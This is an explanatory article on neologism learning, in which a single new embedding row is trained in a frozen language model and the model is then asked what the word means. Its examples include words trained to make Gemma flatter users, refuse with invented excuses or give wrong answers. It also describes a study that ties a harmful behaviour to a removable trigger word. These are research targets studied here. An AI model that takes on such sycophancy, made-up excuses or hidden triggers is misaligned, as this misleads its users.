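# Can a language model say what a newly learned word means to it?

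## What it means to teach a model a word and ask for its meaning

Neologism learning is a method for adding a new word to a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher collects examples of some behaviour, such as very short or flattering answers, and trains the word until including it in a request produces that behaviour, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The researcher can then ask the model in ordinary English what the word means.

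Sometimes the answer is good. Reliable answers would be very useful, because anyone could find out what a model had learned from examples by asking it. But it is hard to know how far to trust the answers, because chatbots easily produce confident definitions, and a definition can sound right while having little to do with how the word works.

### Tokens, embeddings and a frozen model

Language models take in text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The number of distinct words in a collection of text keeps growing as the collection grows, so no fixed list of whole words could cover a language, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). With word parts, a model whose training text never included *lower* can still read it as *low* plus *er*. Typical lists run from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, but Gemma 3, a family of models that Google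 released for anyone to download, uses a list of about 262,000 (Gemma Team, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The version of Gemma 3 with about four billion parameters uses 2,560 numbers per token, according to the *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page of the Gemma documentation. The model stores these lists in a table with a row for each token. It reads a token by looking up its row, and doesn't use the spelling after that. Training gives words with similar uses similar numbers. For example, Jurafsky and Martin plot embeddings from an older program, word2vec, and the nearest neighbours of *sweet* are words like *honey*, *candy* and *chocolate*.

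The rest of the model uses the rows for all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this many times to produce a long answer.

A model's parameters are all the numbers set during training, both in the table and in the rest of the model. The Gemma model has about 675 million in the table and 3.2 billion in the other parts that process language. Freezing a model means keeping all its parameters fixed.

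A learned word is one extra row of 2,560 numbers in the model's embedding table. Training changes only that row and leaves the model's nearly 3.9 billion existing weights alone, so the model processes a prompt without the new word exactly as it did before. Fine-tuning changes those existing weights, so it doesn't guarantee this.

### A word for wrong answers

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained one such word, ~wrong (the tilde marks a learned word), only on incorrect answers. They used the four-billion-parameter Gemma, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Each training example consisted of an ordinary question, the request "Give me a ~wrong answer", and an incorrect answer. The new row started as a copy of the row for *single*, a word unrelated to truth or error, and training adjusted it until wrong answers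 became likely whenever ~wrong appeared in the request.

The name ~wrong is for human readers. The model receives the row of numbers instead, so the researchers could have called the word ~teapot and got the same results.

Then they asked the model to describe ~wrong responses and gave it the first few words of the reply to continue from. The model wrote that such responses show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

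The researchers found this surprising because the model had seen many examples of behaviour but never a definition. A stronger model had written the wrong answers under an instruction to get things wrong, but Gemma never saw that instruction. Training rewarded Gemma only for producing wrong answers after a particular request, not for describing anything. A row of numbers that triggered wrong answers after "Give me a" and meant nothing anywhere else would have worked just as well. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a web post that summarises the research, says the group wanted to find out whether the new word behaves like a word in general or like a flag that is either on or off.

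People often learn words from how they are used. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who has never met the word *ongchoi* and reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Anyone who has read similar things about spinach and chard will correctly conclude that ongchoi is a leafy green (English speakers sometimes call it water spinach). The general idea, which linguists since the 1950s have called the distributional hypothesis, is that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Hewitt and colleagues build their method on it. In their method, a ~wrong answer is whatever kind of answer consistently follows a request for one, and the model is given no other definition.

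Unlike a person learning about ongchoi, who can revise many other beliefs in the process, the frozen model can change only one embedding row. Whatever it then writes about ~wrong has to come from that row and the way the model already processed text before the word existed. If training places the row near words about error and unhelpfulness, the model may well produce a sensible description. But if the row ends up somewhere no ordinary word occupies, nobody can predict how the model will describe it. This could happen, since Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could make the new embeddings unusually large. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out the conditions under which good descriptions appear.

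### Why anyone would want new words for machines

The idea came from an earlier position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a finished study. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and some to both. Hewitt and colleagues expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection, so that a model's notion of sentiment, or of good code, is never quite the same as a person's.

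They take this as given, but offer examples from board games. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move and went on to win. Presumably the program had recognised some pattern that human players had not, and nobody has worked out what it was. In chess, however, people have learned alien concepts from a program. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that went beyond what human players knew, and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title.

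If the premise holds, then interpretability, the effort to explain what goes on inside a model, is partly a problem of communication. When people have trouble communicating with each other, they coin or borrow words. The Dutch *gezelligheid* covers warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. The Korean *jeong* is an affection that grows only over time and can include some hatred, and translating it as "affection" loses most of that meaning. Hewitt and colleagues propose using new words to communicate with machines too. A new word is short and can be combined with the words people already have. To stay in use, it must also be specific enough to tell the listener something and general enough to be worth reusing.

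They also argue for new words because familiar ones can mislead researchers. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. That name can lead people to assume that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new name would remind them that what they found overlaps with sentiment but may differ from it in ways nobody has checked.

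The chess and Go examples show that a machine can hold a useful concept that people lack, but those programs were built to win at games. Language models learn largely from what people write, so one might expect their concepts to be closer to human ones. Hewitt and colleagues consider a similar objection, that bigger models will share more and more human concepts until the gap closes. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that machines that overtake people will widen it again. They also point to prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response, which no human way of reading explains.

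Another objection to asking a model what a word means is that people may already have all the words they need, and that any machine concept can be described in plain English with enough effort. Hewitt and colleagues largely agree, but they argue that the description may be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They add that a paragraph can't be used to form compound words, as "house" can in *houseboat* and *courthouse*.

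This concession matters because asking the model to explain ~wrong in English would be pointless if English could not express what the word means to it. But if Hewitt and colleagues are right that existing words fit machine concepts badly, the answer will often be a rough gloss, as "affection" is for *jeong*. Both claims can be true, so the question for any particular description is how rough it is.

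The first two learned words had no descriptions. One was for length. To create it, the researchers took instructions that asked a Gemma model to ensure an answer of 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, and replaced *ensure* with a new word that had its own embedding. The ordinary model never met the requested length on the test questions, but many of its answers did with the new word.

The other word was for diversity, and its test was a guessing game in which the model had to find a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 percent chance of finding the number within ten tries, and better than 99 percent within forty. Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20 percent chance even in a hundred tries. Adding the diversity word to the prompt raised its chances sharply.

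Both are small demonstrations of control, in which adding the word changes the model's behaviour. Only the later paper, with the word ~wrong, asked the model what such a word meant.

### Three questions about a description

A model's description of a learned word can be right or wrong in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse.

1. *Is it fluent?* Does it read as a clear account of something?
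2. *Does it match the intended concept?* Is it what the people who chose the training examples had in mind?
3. *Does it predict what the word does?* When the word appears in a request, do the outputs change in the way described?

Language models are best at writing clear English, so the fluency of a description is little evidence that it is accurate. Hewitt and colleagues themselves warn that a description may be "unrelated or hallucinated".

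The model's description of ~wrong is fluent, but it is less clear whether it matches the intended concept. The researchers wanted answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia has given a complete, coherent and meaningful answer that is wrong. The model's description fits a broken answer better than a mistaken one. Both are bad answers, so the description is close, but a reader who had only the description might never guess that the training examples were about error. Answering the third question takes an experiment, such as replacing the word in the prompt with the description and checking whether the model behaves the same way.

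An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A team wants a word for cautious answers. They collect several hundred replies that hedge and admit doubt, without noticing that every reply is also exactly two sentences long. Training captures only the length, so the finished word, ~careful, makes the model answer in two sentences with complete confidence. The team then asks the model what ~careful means.

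The model might define the word as "answers that admit uncertainty and avoid claiming too much". This definition is fluent and exactly what the team wanted, but it doesn't describe the word the model actually learned. This is the most worrying reply because the team would be delighted with it and stop investigating.

The model might define the word as "answers that make their point in two sentences". This is the much more valuable reply, because it is true and the team can learn from it that something is wrong with their examples. They would still be disappointed, since it misses the concept they were after.

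The model might instead write "two, stop, brief, two", which is hardly a description. But if someone pasted that string into a prompt and the model answered in two sentences, the string would pass the third test while failing the first. People may therefore still be unable to predict a behaviour from a description that reproduces it in the model.

Which question matters most depends on what the word is for. A team that trains a word to control a model can ask all three, because it can compare the model's description with the concept it intended. Someone who trains a word on an unnamed pattern to find out what the pattern is has no intended concept to check against, so they can't answer the second question and must rely on the answer to the third.

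## Training a word that can be questioned

A learned word has to affect the model's answers before it makes sense to ask what the word means. If ~flattery didn't change Gemma's answers, a useless description of it might only mean that there was nothing to describe. It also helps if the word works in more than one sentence, because the training never included a question about its meaning.

### Questions, answers and pairs

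Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words, each for a different kind of answer: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, overuse of the word *like*, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. For each word, they took 700 questions from LIMA, a public collection of varied questions and instructions, and had a stronger language model answer them in the required style. The instruction for flattery was "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". For refusals, the stronger model had to make up an excuse. The instruction for single sentences was several lines long and included the promise of a $5,000 tip. With three samples per question, each word had 2,100 training examples.

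As with ~wrong, a fixed request replaced the instruction in Gemma's training prompts, so a prompt might read "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~flattery answer." Each prompt has a chosen response, which is flattering, and a rejected response, which is the kind of ordinary answer the model gives by default.

Four of the words, including ~wrong, started as copies of the row for *single*. For the three words about length, the researchers chose *accurate* as the initial word. Presumably they avoided *single* for ~single-sentence because it would have hinted at the meaning. Training can move the row far from its initial word, though traces of that word can appear in the model's descriptions.

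*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers learns from any difference between the two, including differences the researcher doesn't care about. The paper tested this kind of training on a Llama model. When a stronger model made the better answers by lightly revising Llama's own, training raised Llama's score on a hard benchmark by up to 7.65 points. When the stronger model wrote the better answers from scratch, the same training lowered the score.

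The pairs for the seven words also contrast a stronger model's fresh answer with an ordinary one. So ~flattery could come to mean the stronger model's usual layout and phrasing as well as flattery, and an accurate description of the word would then have to mention both. The invented word ~careful had a worse version of this problem, because its examples all happened to be two sentences long.

### The loss

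Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how poorly the new word works. The training program calculates how a small change to each of the 2,560 numbers in the new row would affect the loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats. The simplest choice, a likelihood loss, falls as the chosen response becomes more probable and ignores the rejected one. Hewitt and colleagues tried this, then switched to APO-up, a loss that uses both responses.

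Let *c* be the amount by which the log-probability of the chosen response has risen since training began, and *r* the same amount for the rejected response. Both start at zero, and either can become negative. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how quickly the loss levels off as the responses improve. Hewitt and colleagues set β to 0.2 in the experiments for their earlier position paper.

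The part containing *c − r*, the contrast term, falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. On its own, this term is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. The part containing only *c*, the anchor, falls when the chosen response becomes more probable, regardless of the rejected one.

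The anchor is needed because the contrast term depends only on how much the flattering answer gains relative to the ordinary one. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the flattering answer by 10 and that of the ordinary answer by 20. The flattering answer has gained 10 relative to the ordinary one, so with β at 0.2 the contrast term drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model is now less likely to give the flattering answer than before training. The lost probability has gone to other text, which may be gibberish. Hewitt and colleagues saw this in their early experiments, where both responses became less probable and the model's writing degenerated. With the anchor, the same change raises the total loss from 1.39 to 2.25, so training moves away from it.

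Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should know that the preprint has a wrong sign in this formula. Written out in full, *c − r* is

log [p(chosen) / p(rejected)] − log [p₀(chosen) / p₀(rejected)]

where p is the probability under the word as it now stands and p₀ the probability under the word as it was before training. Hewitt and colleagues print a plus where the minus should be. The position paper has the same plus in its formula, but its description in words, in which the loss measures the ratio relative to the original ratio, requires a minus. The original work on anchored losses supports the minus too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues concentrate on two other members of the family and not on APO-up, but they give the DPO formula that APO-up builds on, and it subtracts.

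The plus is probably a misprint that passed from one paper to the next. If someone programmed it, training would still push each pair in the right direction, but the pairs that the model found hardest would wrongly dominate. Suppose the untrained word leaves the ordinary answer ahead of the flattering one by 50 in log-probability. With the minus, the contrast term starts at its neutral value of 0.69 and any progress lowers it. With the plus, the term would reach 0.69 only once the flattering answer was ahead by 50.

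### How well the seven words work

The researchers tested each word on 100 other LIMA questions. They counted words or sentences where they could, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, rate flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10. The gap closed is how far the word moves Gemma from its default behaviour towards that of the training examples, as a share of the full distance.

| Word | Measure | Default | Training examples | With the word | Gap closed | Gap closed with likelihood loss |
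|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ~long | words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% | 4% |
| ~short | words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% | 103% |
| ~single-sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 99% |
| ~like | share of words that are *like* | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% | 30% |
| ~flattery | rating | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 65% |
| ~refusal | rating | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 79% |
| ~wrong | rating | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 110% |
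| Average | | | | | 92% | 70% |

Six of the seven words produce answers that closely match their training examples, and some overshoot them. For instance, ~short produces 54-word answers, though its examples averaged 90 words. Only ~long falls well short, adding about 270 words to an answer when its examples were over 730 words longer than usual.

APO-up averages 92 percent and the likelihood loss averages 70, but four words account for nearly all of the gap. The choice of loss made a huge difference to ~like and hardly any to ~short or ~single-sentence, and ~wrong did slightly better with the likelihood loss. So the word with the best-known description would have worked without any of the more complex methods described above.

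The better loss matters a great deal for interpreting the model's description of ~like. If the model described the version that closed only 30 percent of the gap and left out the word *like*, nobody could tell whether the model had failed to describe ~like or training had failed to produce the habit. The same omission with the stronger version would be much clearer evidence of a failure to describe. This caution also applies to ~long, although ~long adds 270 words to an answer, which gives the model something to describe.

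Instead of training Gemma, a researcher could put examples in the prompt and let the model work out the word from them. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on five of the seven concepts, using ten examples of an invented word, ~foo. Gemma closed 46 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 100 percent for the trained words. The comparison is uneven because training used 2,100 examples. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, closed 96 percent from ten examples, so Gemma's small size seems to explain most of its shortfall.

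The seven concepts are all easy to put into words, so the researchers also tried five less obvious ones, picked at random from AxBench, a benchmark for comparing ways of steering models. They included references to islands and forms of the word *write*. This time Gemma wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the two no longer differed in authorship. Judges scored answers from 0 to 2, combining how well they showed the concept, how fluent they were and how well they followed the user's instruction. Answers written with the islands word scored 1.89, compared with 1.92 for answers written with a plain description of the concept and 0.4 for answers with neither. The weakest of the five words, for payments and salaries, scored 1.54, compared with 1.72 for the plain description. Its answers showed the concept perfectly but tended to stray from what the user had asked.

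The method also works on a model from another company. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on Mistral 7B. Their ~short closed 95.5 percent of the gap, and ~kidmode, for answers a schoolchild could follow, closed 69 percent. Giving the model the English instruction behind the training data did about as well for short answers and better for child-friendly ones, at 86 percent. For control alone, typing the instruction would often be easier. The learned word is more interesting when nobody has an instruction to type, or when the aim is to see how the model describes the word.

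### One sentence or many

The basic training always uses the same request, "Give me a ~concept answer." A word trained this way might work only as a trigger in that sentence. The model can still learn something from the wording, because the new word appears where English would use an adjective to describe the answer.

Hewitt and colleagues retrained five of the words with sixteen templates. Ten were ordinary requests, such as "Give me an answer which is ~concept", and six were negated, such as "Give me a not ~concept answer." For the negated requests, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses, so that asking for a "not ~flattery" answer should produce ordinary behaviour. They then tested the words in several kinds of request, some with wording that did not appear in the training prompts.

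| Kind of request | One template | Sixteen templates | Sixteen templates and norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Other wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two words together | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 86% | 89% |

The words trained on a single sentence lose about a quarter of their effect when the request changes slightly. A pure trigger would lose all of its effect, so even this basic training produces something that behaves partly like a word. Training on many templates removes most of the loss, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the templates, because the researchers generally also trained those versions for ten times as many steps.

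The score for the negated rows is 100 minus the gap closed, so a score of 100 means that "not ~flattery" produced no more flattery than usual. A word with no effect would also score 100, so these scores can't show that the model combined the word with *not* as a reader of English would.

A small demonstration by Park and colleagues is more suggestive, although it covers only one question. They asked Mistral to explain natural language processing in a ~kidmode answer, a not ~kidmode answer and an anti-~kidmode answer, and the explanations became steadily more technical. Their single training template contained no negation, so the model must have applied its existing understanding of *not* and *anti-* to the new word. But their rejected responses were deliberately full of jargon, so the training pairs already defined a scale from childish to technical.

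The seven words that Hewitt and colleagues later asked the model to describe seem to have been trained on a single template. A word that loses a quarter of its effect in "Give me an answer which is ~wrong" might lose more in "describe what ~wrong responses are". The researchers guarded against this by including the original training sentence in most of their questions. Words trained on many templates might be better suited to such questions, but published comparisons of the two kinds cover only control.

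### Keeping the vector a normal size

The norm limit in the last column of the table is meant to stop training from making the new vector unusually long, which could make the model's answers about the word hard to predict.

Hewitt and colleagues added a penalty to the loss equal to 0.1 times the amount by which the vector's length exceeds 1. A vector of length 5 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one of length 1 or less adds nothing. For words trained on many templates, the penalty helped in most kinds of request. The biggest change was for ~like, which closed 62 percent of the gap without the penalty and 116 percent with it in the original training sentence. But the penalty cut the score for two words together from 76 percent to 54, and nobody has explained why.

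A vector of ordinary size should be easier for the model to treat as a word, and so perhaps easier to describe. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't compare descriptions with and without the size limit, though that comparison would take little effort.

### A word the model can read but not write

Gemma can read ~wrong in a prompt but can't write it in a reply. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token on its original list, which doesn't include the learned word. In the position-paper experiments, Hewitt and colleagues kept the model from writing the new token by setting its score to minus infinity whenever the model generated text. They expected to teach models in later work where and when to use new words.

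People learning a foreign language also understand some words that they never use, but Gemma can't produce the new word at all. It can't begin a sentence with "~wrong answers are" unless a researcher types those words for it, and it has to describe the word entirely in vocabulary it already had.

Park and colleagues left the new token available for the model to write. When asked to describe ~kidmode answers, Mistral occasionally produced words that don't exist, such as *mutexpoitary* and *poornessily*. It defined *poornessily* as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand, which is a fair description of ~kidmode. Park and colleagues suspect that these words were failed attempts to produce ~kidmode, because no training response had contained it. That could be right, but they give only a couple of examples and don't report how often it happened. Asking the same questions with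 the token blocked would show whether the invented words go away.

### Learning from definitions instead

A new word can also be taught from definitions. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) collected many definitions of a concept and replaced the concept's name with a new token throughout. They then trained only that token's embedding, using the standard next-token prediction loss.

A good description of a word learned this way would be far less surprising than Gemma's description of ~wrong. The training text consists of sentences explaining the concept, which Gemma did not have for ~wrong. Training adjusts the new vector to make those sentences more probable, so a correct definition could be little more than recall.

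Surprisingly, training a word on definitions can change a model's behaviour. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on definitions of hallucination, meaning a model's habit of making things up, and then used it in prompts that asked the model to answer factual questions from memory. The model invented more answers when the prompt asked for hallucination, and fewer when the prompt asked for its absence, mainly because it declined to answer more often. They got a similar two-way effect with recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form. Using the token also interfered less with other instructions, such as a request to ask follow-up questions, than pasting all the definitions into the prompt did.

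They also trained tokens for the Eiffel Tower and for an imaginary "Austral Tower", to see what such embeddings capture and where they fall short. The imaginary tower is a useful check because a model that describes it correctly can't be drawing on facts from its earlier training. Hewitt and colleagues have no equivalent check for ~wrong or ~flattery, since Gemma had already learned each concept before its token was trained. But definitions can only teach a concept that someone can already define, so they don't help with a pattern that people have noticed in a model's behaviour but can't yet name.

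## Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues never gave Gemma a definition of any of its seven words, so they had to ask it for one. In an early, informal experiment, they told Gemma to list ten synonyms for ~single-sentence. Its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed ten matching words. One of them, *lack*, turned out to be more interesting than it looked. Their later prompts constrain Gemma's answers much more tightly.

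### The parts of a question

One of these later prompts, about ~wrong, has four parts:

- *The question* is "Before you answer, describe what ~wrong responses are."
- *The framing sentence*, "I'm trying to understand your behavior", gives a reason for asking. Some prompts leave it out.
- *The trained request*, "Give me a ~wrong answer", is the sentence in which Gemma learned the word.
- *The prefill*, "Ok, ~wrong responses are characterized by", is the beginning of Gemma's reply. The researchers write it, and Gemma has to carry on from there.

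The trained request makes sure that the word has its usual effect. In training, though, this request always followed a real question. Here the framing sentence, which Hewitt and colleagues call a placeholder, replaces the question, so there is nothing to answer. Gemma sometimes mistook the framing sentence for a question. In one reply about ~single-sentence, it quoted the sentence back as "your question" and answered that it was designed to be helpful. In other replies it made up an answer without any question, such as "The sky is blue."

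The prefill works because a model computes each new token from all the text so far in the same way, whoever wrote it. After "responses are characterized by", nearly every likely continuation is a description. Without a prefill, models often treat the learned word as a typing error. A likely reason is that Gemma can't write the word and never saw it in a training answer. The prefill avoids this problem by writing the word for Gemma.

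Hewitt and colleagues worded the prefills so that they commit Gemma to answering but don't suggest any particular answer. The drawback is that Gemma is also committed to answering when it has no information about the word's meaning. Even if the row for ~wrong were random noise, Gemma would very probably complete "characterized by" with a characteristic.

Other prefills assume more. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of models that describe their own habits, pairs twelve questions with openings such as "Yes. One behavior you may find unusual is that I sometimes". The study calls the effect a "disclosure frame", and the opening already assumes that there is something to disclose. The prefill for ~wrong assumes only that ~wrong responses have something in common, which the training data guarantees.

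Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, change the training instead. They want a new word to become the trigger for a harmful behaviour, so that they can remove the word before anyone uses the model. They train an output row along with the usual input row, which lets the model write the word. They also train the model on direct questions, such as whether a given answer contains the behaviour that the word stands for, or which of two answers contains more of it. The correct reply to a question about which behaviour an answer contains is the new word, not an English explanation. A model that defined the word in English would therefore still be going beyond its training, though perhaps not far, because one type of question is about which of three changes would remove the behaviour, and the right choice could give away much of a definition.

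### Four kinds of question

The full questionnaire has twelve prompts, made from four kinds of question.

| Kind | What it asks for | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | five synonyms for the word | "Okay, here's a list of 5 synonyms for ~wrong:" |
| Description | what ~wrong responses are | "Okay, ~wrong responses are characterized by" |
| Tone | the sentiment with which Gemma will respond | "Okay, I'll use a very ~wrong tone that" |
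| Instruction | an honest description of how Gemma will respond, worded so that it would cause the behaviour if someone used it as an instruction | "Here's an instruction that would cause my behavior:" and an opening quotation mark |

Each kind appears in three versions: one with no framing sentence, one with a sentence saying that the user is trying to understand Gemma's behaviour, and one with a sentence saying that the user is trying to understand Gemma "as a language model".

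Synonym and description questions are about the word. Tone and instruction questions ask Gemma to predict its next response, and the word appears only in the trained request and, for tone questions, in the prefill.

The framing changes the answers, sometimes for the worse. When the framing mentioned language models, Gemma's ~flattery reply mistakenly congratulated the *user* on being an impressive language model with unrivalled processing speed. In two of the ~like replies, Gemma explained that it isn't really a person, which is true but has nothing to do with ~like. When asked about tone for ~wrong without a framing sentence, Gemma promised to be enthusiastic and slightly confused. With either framing sentence, Gemma promised to be friendly and helpful and to help the user understand it, as almost any chatbot would.

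### Naming a behaviour and displaying it

Hewitt and colleagues print all twelve answers for four of the words: ~wrong, ~flattery, ~like and ~single-sentence. These answers are much more mixed than the two about ~wrong in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which both come from description questions.

Description questions worked best for ~single-sentence. All three replies describe such a response as one complete sentence, and one adds that it has no introductory phrases. Gemma never saw the instruction used to produce the training answers, which also ruled out any commentary before or after the sentence. Gemma took several sentences to explain this, so it didn't follow the behaviour it described. It also added a requirement of its own, that the sentence be an exact quotation or the same every time.

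For ~flattery, by contrast, a reader would learn more from the tone of two of the three descriptions than from what they say. The first description says that ~flattery responses are stilted, overly formal and "almost robotic", with a neutral tone, which is close to the opposite of flattery. The other two describe a playful way of dodging questions, but both are full of praise. One calls the user's inquiry "fantastic and insightful", and the other says that brilliant minds have used the technique for centuries.

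The descriptions of ~like are about responses that contain a single, focused thought or break an idea into its smallest parts. These descriptions and the synonym lists fit the initial word, *single*, better than the trained behaviour. None of the twelve answers mentions overusing the word *like*, yet the answers overuse it, especially the ones about tone. One answer about tone starts with a promise to be "like, super enthusiastic" in the manner of an excited puppy, then gets stuck repeating the word "really" dozens of times.

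For ~flattery, the questions about tone drew the most accurate answers. Gemma's answers described responding with warmth and "playful admiration", and acknowledging the user's "exceptional intellect". For ~single-sentence, the tone questions drew "direct" and "factual", which are accurate but would fit many other kinds of answer. No kind of question was best for every word, and Hewitt and colleagues also found that some questions drew nothing useful about some words.

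It isn't surprising that Gemma displays a behaviour while failing to name it. The trained request is in every prompt, so the word affects whatever Gemma writes next, including a description. A display is good evidence that the word still works in an unfamiliar prompt, but Gemma can produce one without having any account of the word. Displays are still useful to people, since anyone who read the ~like transcripts would spot the habit within seconds, but the description would then come from the reader rather than from Gemma.

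The answers about ~wrong are harder to sort, because if the word works, it should make Gemma's answers wrong, including its answers about ~wrong. Some plainly demonstrate wrongness. After listing five synonyms that all mean *small*, Gemma gave "big" as the answer. The enthusiastic reply described discovering a solid, reliable way to measure the water in a glass: a really big spoon. Other replies promise to be friendly, clear and informative, and the text alone doesn't show whether these are Gemma's ordinary manner, a failed attempt at description, or a perfectly good ~wrong answer.

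Hewitt and colleagues are more impressed by one of the description answers, which says that ~wrong responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". They read it as saying specifically that the model will give incorrect answers. It does come closer to that than the mentions of truncated sentences and missing words, but people often understand a question perfectly well and still get it wrong.

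### Random words and a chatbot called Zenith

The instruction questions drew the longest and strangest answers. For ~wrong, the first reply is an instruction to answer every question with a word picked at random from a list that includes *banana*, *purple* and *quantum*. Each word also has its own rule. For example, *purple* means answering "yes" and *elephant* means writing a short poem. The second reply is a request for a guide to building a self-aware AI out of household materials, after which Gemma produces a string of random characters and writes, "I'm not sure why I did that."

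The third reply is an instruction to play a deeply philosophical chatbot named Zenith, who writes 500 to 700 words at a time and always opens with the same line about the echo of existence. None of the three instructions calls for an incorrect answer, and a model could follow the Zenith one while saying only true things.

The prefill may partly explain this. It contains no learned word, and it introduces an instruction and ends with an open quotation mark. Text that begins this way often continues with a chatbot prompt, and such prompts tend to include elaborate personas. Gemma can produce a plausible persona without drawing on ~wrong.

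The ~flattery instructions fit this explanation. All three are prompts that contain lavish praise for the imagined AI assistant reading them, describing it as brilliant and insightful. None includes an instruction to praise the user.

Only ~single-sentence produced an instruction that someone could use as written, which was to respond with a single, concise, factual statement and not acknowledge the prompt. The other two replies for that word were instructions to quote something from earlier in the conversation, in one case "regardless of context or relevance". Telling Gemma in the question to be "honest and introspective" doesn't seem to have helped.

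### Condensing twelve answers into one instruction

Hewitt and colleagues pooled the answers to all twelve questions, since any of them might contain a useful remark. They gave the answers to a summariser, Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a baseline transcript in which Gemma answered nearly the same questions without the learned word. In the baseline, for example, Gemma describes what characterises its own responses. If Gemma promises to be friendly and helpful in both transcripts, Gemini can't learn anything about ~wrong from the promise. Gemini then writes a single instruction that can replace the word in a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues intend the result to measure the total useful information in the answers, not the quality of any one of them.

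The sources of the instruction for ~wrong are easy to see. It tells a model to be either "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused" or brief and completely unhelpful. The enthusiasm comes from the tone answer with the spoon. The suggestion to reply with a random word from a small list comes from the reply about bananas, and the suggestion to include misspellings comes from one of the descriptions. The instruction omits Zenith and also the friendly, helpful manner, perhaps because that manner also appeared in the baseline. It doesn't tell the model to say anything false, but it scored very well when the researchers put it in place of ~wrong.

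Some of the other instructions would be easier for people to understand. The one for ~long calls for exhaustive detail and encourages digressions, the one for ~short calls for exceptional concision, and the one for ~single-sentence requires the answer to be a single, complete sentence. The instruction for ~flattery is just as clear, and begins by calling for a warm compliment on the user's intelligence or curiosity. But none of Gemma's twelve answers contained such an instruction. Gemini must have inferred it from Gemma's predictions about its tone or from the many compliments it was shown, so Gemini may be partly responsible for this description.

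The instructions for ~like and ~refusal are less clear. The ~like instruction mentions frequent use of "like", but only as one of several informal fillers, among directions to sound solitary, introspective and awkward. It also includes a direction for the model to describe itself as a collection of data, a remark that had entered Gemma's answers through the framing sentences. The ~refusal instruction describes a rigid, procedural persona that gives vague or incomplete replies and sometimes outputs stray symbols. It omits the behavior in the training answers, which declined the user's request and made up an excuse.

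### The same questions on Mistral

Park and colleagues asked Mistral 7B the same twelve questions about their own two words, ~short and ~kidmode. The model gave sensible synonyms. For ~short they included *brief*, *concise* and *succinct*, but also *momentary* and *transient*, which suit a length of time better than a length of text. For ~kidmode they included *childlike*, *innocent* and *simple*.

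Two of the ~short replies add that these words are similar in meaning to "Average", which makes no sense as a remark about brevity. Park and colleagues had started ~short from the row for *general*, so "Average" may be standing in for ~short. Gemma made a similar mistake when it introduced a ~single-sentence answer as an example of an "accurate" answer, since ~single-sentence had started from *accurate*. Both models seem to have used a nearby ordinary word where the learned one belonged.

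Mistral's descriptions are clearer than most of Gemma's. It wrote that ~short responses are concise, clear and direct, and that ~kidmode responses are easy for children to understand and avoid technical jargon. Mistral was never given the instruction used to produce the ~kidmode training answers, which specified "no technical jargon" and a reader in grade school. Its descriptions may be clearer because it is a larger model than Gemma, or because the two concepts are easy. The training pairs may also have helped, since the rejected answers were highly technical for ~kidmode and over 400 words long for ~short, which made the contrast clear.

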